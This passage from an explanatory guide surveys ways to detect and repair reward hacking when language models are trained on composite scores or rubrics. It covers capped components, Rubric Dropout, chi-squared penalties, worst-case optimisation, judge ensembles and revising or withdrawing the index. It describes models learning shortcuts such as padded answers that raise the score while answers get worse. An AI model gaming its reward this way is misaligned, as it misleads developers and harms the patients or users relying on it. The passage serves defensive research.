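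The 1.7 points are one standard error of the difference between two versions on 300 questions. Choosing the earliest version within that margin loses little if the curve is nearly flat around its peak, and an earlier version has had less time to learn shortcuts that the check cannot detect.

However high the chosen version's index, the developer should use it only if the 95% interval for the doctors' rate of preference for it lies entirely above 50%. If their true rate of preference is 60%, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of passing this test.

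## What to do when the index fails

Going back to the best earlier version of the model limits the damage, but the developer still has a faulty index and a model that may be only slightly better than the untrained one. Possible repairs range from capping one component to giving up training on the index. The milder repairs keep the same components and change how training uses them, so they cannot add anything the index leaves out.

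### Capping each component

Many components help only up to a point. For example, a patient benefits from reading about a few warning signs, but not forty. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the value at which each component stops helping, which they call its *proxy point*, and trained a model not to push any component past it. To their knowledge, theirs was the first study of overoptimisation in composite rewards.

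The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to read part of an everyday conversation from the DailyDialog dataset and write the next line. The index had two components, both of which compared the model's line with the one in the transcript. The METEOR score measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier labels both lines as having the same purpose, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. When they trained the model on either component alone, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell.

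Proxy points found separately for each component can mislead when the components interact. Suppose quality is 12x + 12y − x² − y² − xy, where the last term reflects the reader's limited patience for both components together. With y at 0, quality peaks at x = 6, and with x at 0, it peaks at y = 6. Capping both components at 6 gives a quality of 36, the same as raising only one of them to 6. The best joint caps are 4 and 4, which give 48. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted quality as a function of both scores and used the highest point of the fitted surface. This joint point differed from the separate ones because the two components were correlated, and it worked better as a pair of caps.

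To keep the model at these caps, they replaced the fixed weights with *Lagrange multipliers*, which are weights that change during training. If component i currently averages vᵢ and its cap is θᵢ, its multiplier changes in proportion to

θᵢ − vᵢ.

The cap on the average intent score was 0.48. While the average is below the cap, at 0.40 for example, the weight on intent rises. If the average reaches 0.50, the weight falls and can become negative, so training pushes the score back down. The rest of the reward favours staying close to the starting model.

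This method gave better quality than fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned both with ten preliminary runs. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. A version that stopped rewarding a component above its cap but didn't push it back down did slightly worse, possibly because its intent score kept rising past the cap. Caps 10% too high or too low also reduced quality.

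The weak point is the measure of quality, which averaged six other automatic metrics, three for overlap with the transcript and three for the variety and length of the text. The researchers chose these metrics so that quality would fall when either component went too high, and did not try to model what people prefer. The experiment therefore shows that caps can work where a peak exists, but not how often peaks occur or whether people would have preferred the capped model's lines. Finding the caps also requires repeated access to a reference score. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the access needed by searching for the caps during a single longer run, but they warn that the search was easy because few pairs of caps were achievable in their setting.

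A developer can also cap credit within each answer. In the chest-pain checklist, the four criteria for explaining the condition are worth 2.0 points together, twice the 1.0 for mentioning the ambulance. Capping those four at 0.9 in total gives the short answer 1.9 points and the long one 1.8. A model can still gain by explaining more and mentioning the ambulance less often until its answers reach the cap, after which more explanation adds nothing to the score. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a different kind of cap, which applies to a component's average over many answers.

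### Changing the index at every step

A model can learn a shortcut more easily if the same criterion rewards it every time. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random share of the criteria at each training step. If mₖ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, the reward is

Σ mₖwₖsₖ ÷ Σ mₖwₖ,

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise. All the answers to a question face the same reduced checklist, so the comparison between them remains fair. At least three criteria always stay, and evaluation uses the full checklist. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

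Dropout leaves the average incentives almost unchanged. Before the algorithm standardises the rewards, dropping a share f of the criteria multiplies an answer's expected lead over its group by 1 − f, whichever criteria the lead comes from. But dropout makes a lead on one criterion noisier than an equal lead spread over many. Suppose one answer leads its group by one point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. With half the criteria dropped at random, both leads average 0.5, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second only 0.16. The model should therefore learn broad improvements more reliably than tricks that satisfy one criterion. The paper offers this as an intuition, and its experiments do not show that it explains the results.

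The table gives the stronger judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600, after the models trained without dropout had passed their peaks.

| Model | HealthBench-Hard: none dropped | 30% | 50% | ResearchQA: none dropped | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

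The largest gain was 7 points, and the smallest medical model gained nothing when half the criteria were dropped. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, because the researchers repeated only the medical 4B run. With half the criteria dropped, the repeat averaged 23.1, which removes the 3-point gain. The science results are more convincing because the differences are larger and every dropout run beat its baseline.

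Dropout slows the decline without stopping it. By step 600, the 8B science model's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8. Dropout therefore adds little for a developer who saves a version near the peak, but it helps more when the developer cannot check the model often.

Checklists often contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. In a medical checklist about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common arm injury, four of the 16 criteria reward explaining the anatomy, and one of these requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If a requirement appears in three criteria and each drops out half the time, the requirement is absent only one time in eight. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement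 is absent half the time. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of field and model size. The 2.8 again depends on which medical 4B runs the researchers compared. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces it to about 0.9.

Another intervention in the paper gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. It scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, below the 28.2 without any intervention, but a gap that small could be chance.

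Dropout addresses a judge's mistakes on individual criteria. It cannot add a missing criterion or correct a wrong weight, because it leaves the incentives unchanged on average. It can also drop a vital criterion, such as the one about the ambulance. The paper suggests that some criteria could be exempt from dropout but does not test this.

### Penalising distance from the starting model

Most training already penalises KL divergence, so the simplest way to respond more strongly is to increase that penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different measure of distance, the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared). It averages the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability and subtracts 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

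The χ² divergence therefore penalises answers that were rare before training much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If training raises the probability of a padded answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the KL divergence is about 0.04 and the χ² divergence is about 1. If the probability starts at 1 in a million instead, the KL divergence is about 0.08 and the χ² divergence is about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a guarantee that uses this measure. Let r be the correlation between index and target under the starting policy, and let g be the gain in the index, measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. The gain in the target, also in standard deviations, is then at least

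(1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

This is positive only if the index gains enough for the distance the policy has moved. The formula can be applied to best-of-n selection. If the index scores for each question follow a normal distribution and no two answers tie, the χ² divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The guarantee then requires these correlations between index and target among answers to the same question:

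| Candidates searched (n) | Gain in index (g) | χ² divergence | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.3 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 499 | 0.99 |

An index with a correlation of 0.7 is thus certain to help in a search of ten candidates, but not in a search of a hundred. The target may still improve in larger searches, as it does when the errors are normally distributed. But the requirement is not absurdly strict, because in the invented medical example near the start, choosing from 100 candidates left patients worse off than no selection, even though the index and target had a correlation of 0.92.

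Reinforcement learning usually moves a model much further than this. The χ² divergence is at least e^KL − 1, so a KL divergence of 6 implies a χ² divergence above 400. With a correlation of 0.7, the index would have to rise by more than 14 standard deviations, which is impossible for most scores between 0 and 1. The argument for using the χ² penalty on a heavily trained language model therefore depends on experiments.

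Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare policies by their *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares only the actions chosen in each situation, and small changes in action can add up. In the blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the starting policy's actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that answers single questions, but differ for an agent that takes many steps.

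| Setting | True reward, starting policy | With a KL penalty on actions | With a χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Every policy trained with the χ² penalty scored above the starting policy, whereas training without a penalty ended below it in all five settings. In the blood-glucose setting, nearly all the improvement came from comparing occupancy, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48,900. In the tomato setting, the choice of χ² mattered too. In the chatbot setting, the χ² penalty's advantage of 0.1 over the usual KL penalty is small compared with the variation between runs.

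These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A developer without the true reward would have to choose it using a held-out check. Measuring occupancy also requires training a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour.

### Preparing for the worst target that fits

Many different targets could have a correlation of 0.7 with the same index. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible on the worst of these targets. They repeatedly find the target with the assumed correlation that would give the current policy the lowest reward, then improve the policy against that target.

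The calculation has a compact solution. With the index standardised under the starting policy, training maximises

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This is also a lower bound on the gain in the target. If r is 0.7, g is 0.9 and the χ² divergence is 1, it guarantees a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. But the two bounds become positive at the same point, so no more policies count as safe under the new method, and the correlations in the best-of-n table still apply.

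A second version assumes the target is a weighted sum of known features with unknown, non-negative weights. The worst case is then a particular set of weights, which the developer can inspect. This version suits an index that has the right components but may have the wrong weights.

Liu and colleagues compared both versions with their own runs of the occupancy penalty. In some settings, the true rewards are on different scales from those in the previous table.

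| Setting | Starting policy | Occupancy penalty | Worst case over all targets | Worst case over weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Blood glucose | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | not tested |
| Chatbot | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | not tested |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | not tested |

On the actual target, the general method beat the occupancy penalty in two settings and lost in three. On the worst possible target, it did much better in all but the tomato setting. It therefore protects against a poor index but does modestly worse when the index turns out to be fairly good. The comparison slightly favours the occupancy penalty because the original researchers chose its strength using the true reward.

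The developer has to assume a value for the correlation r, and a poor choice can ruin the result. In the tomato setting, assuming 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.2, but 0.7 gave 0.2 and 0.1 gave 0.1, both far below the starting policy's 6.0. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing better is available.

Considering every possible set of weights does not protect against a missing component. In the traffic and pandemic settings, the second version did well under the worst weights for the features in its index. When the worst case could also include features of the true reward missing from the index, it scored lower than the starting policy. A developer can use this version if they doubt the weights, but has to find the missing component if they suspect an omission.

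### Using several scorers

Using several judges can protect against mistakes that only some of them make. Suppose three judges give a padded answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and a sound answer 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. Both answers average 0.7, but if the reward is the lowest score, the sound answer wins by 0.65 to 0.3. If all three judges give the padded answer 0.9, it wins under either rule. Taking the minimum also penalises a good but unusual answer that one judge wrongly scores low, and every extra judge makes training more expensive.

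Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested several ways of combining scorers over four rounds of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between answers. This study used a large reward model in place of people. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the large model chose one answer from each pair, and a small reward model learned from those choices. The researchers then trained a policy on the small model's scores. They usually repeated the four-round process eight times for each method.

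Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far worked about as well as using only the newest one. Training a single new reward model on the choices from every round worked best. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, taking the average or the minimum score worked much better, and both came close to training on the pooled choices by the fourth round. The older models had never learned from the newer policies' answers, which may explain why averaging them in helped so little at first. Combining several models trained on the latest answers might work better.

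Liu and colleagues included an ensemble of reward models in their chatbot experiment. The ensemble ended with the highest index of any method, but its true reward was only 16.1, compared with 16.0 for the starting model. This is a single experiment, but its result is consistent with the reward models sharing most of their errors.

For a checklist, the easier first step is to find which criteria the judge gets wrong, then reword them or use a better judge. Several judges are worth using when expert labels show that their errors differ. At least one judge still has to be kept out of training to serve as a check.

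### Revising the index

When a held-out comparison reveals an omission, the developer has to change the index. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that a designer can do better by updating the index over time than by setting it once and leaving it unchanged.

Their recommendation system shows how this can work. It has four attributes, and an index can cover only two at a time. The designers first reward revenue and engagement (A + B), which raises the target to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). By the time they check, the system has reached (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) and the target has fallen to 19.5. They then switch the index to diversity and well-being (C + D), which are now the attributes most worth improving. The target rises to 20 again, then falls as the system passes (5, 5, 5, 5) in the other direction. If they always switch this early, the target stays between 19.5 and 20, even though neither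 index alone is safe to maximise. If they first check at (7, 7, 1, 1), the target has already fallen to 16.

This scheme requires knowing which attributes have become scarce. Neth's reason for modelling omission is that designers leave out attributes that are hard to measure. The same difficulty can stop them from deciding what to put into the next index. A designer who could measure well-being often enough to guide each revision could probably have included it from the start.

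The objection is strongest for attributes that nobody can measure. Many others can be measured but are too expensive to score for every training answer. For example, doctors cannot grade a million answers, but they can read 200 after each training round and notice if the model has begun to bury urgent advice. The developer can then add a criterion that a cheaper judge can apply. The new criterion is still a proxy, and the model may learn to satisfy it without improving, so each revision needs new edit tests and a new held-out check.

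In the repeated training rounds by Wolf and colleagues, pooling old and new data worked better than using only the latest data, which suggests keeping the answers that exposed earlier faults and testing every revised index on them. Policies that continued from the previous round did not recover after being overoptimised a second time, while those that restarted from the original model improved each round. After revising a checklist, a developer should therefore go back to the starting model, even though this wastes the earlier training.

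Revision also has diminishing returns. Most methods in the study improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. A developer who still finds serious faults after several revisions should consider whether the index can be repaired.

### Withdrawing the index

Stopping when things get worse requires much less knowledge than revising the index. The developer only needs to know that the latest version is worse than an earlier one, not which attribute has fallen. In the recommendation example, designers who compare the feed now with the feed last month could stop near the maximum without measuring diversity. Stopping is weaker than revising the index because it cannot improve anything that the index fails to reward. It also depends on noticing the decline in time, since restoring an earlier version of a model from a saved copy does not undo the harm done to patients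 who used the worse one.

A developer who stops using the index in reinforcement learning can still use it elsewhere. A small best-of-n search applies less optimisation pressure, and the developer can check directly whether the selected answers are better. The developer can also train the model to imitate good answers. In the medical experiments described earlier, imitating sample answers chosen by rubric score raised appropriateness, whereas reinforcement learning on a weighted sum lowered it. The quality of the sample answers may account for much of that difference.

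A developer can also stop training the model to maximise the index but keep calculating it to describe the model's answers. The index may then become informative again, although a model that has already learned to exploit it will still score too highly.

### Matching the response to the fault

The milder repairs take little enough effort to try together, but the main response should depend on the test results. For example, regrouping criteria does little to correct a judge that misinterprets them.

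| Fault | How it shows | First response | If the target still falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | People or judges without the checklist prefer the untrained model | Add the missing component and retrain from the starting model | Stop at the peak, or withdraw the index if nobody can measure what is missing |
| Wrong price | People reject a trade that the index rewards | Correct the weight, or cap the component where it stops helping | Train for the worst plausible weights |
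| Compensation | The total rises while answers fail a vital criterion more often | Regroup the criteria or set a floor, and track how often answers fail it | Cap the credit for minor criteria, or keep separate scores |
| Judge error | A better judge rejects criteria that the training judge accepts | Reword the criteria or replace the judge, and add Rubric Dropout | Take the lowest score from judges whose errors differ |
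| Weak correlation | A component rises without any improvement in what it stands for | Replace it with a measurement closer to the target | Penalise distance more heavily, or use the index only for small searches |
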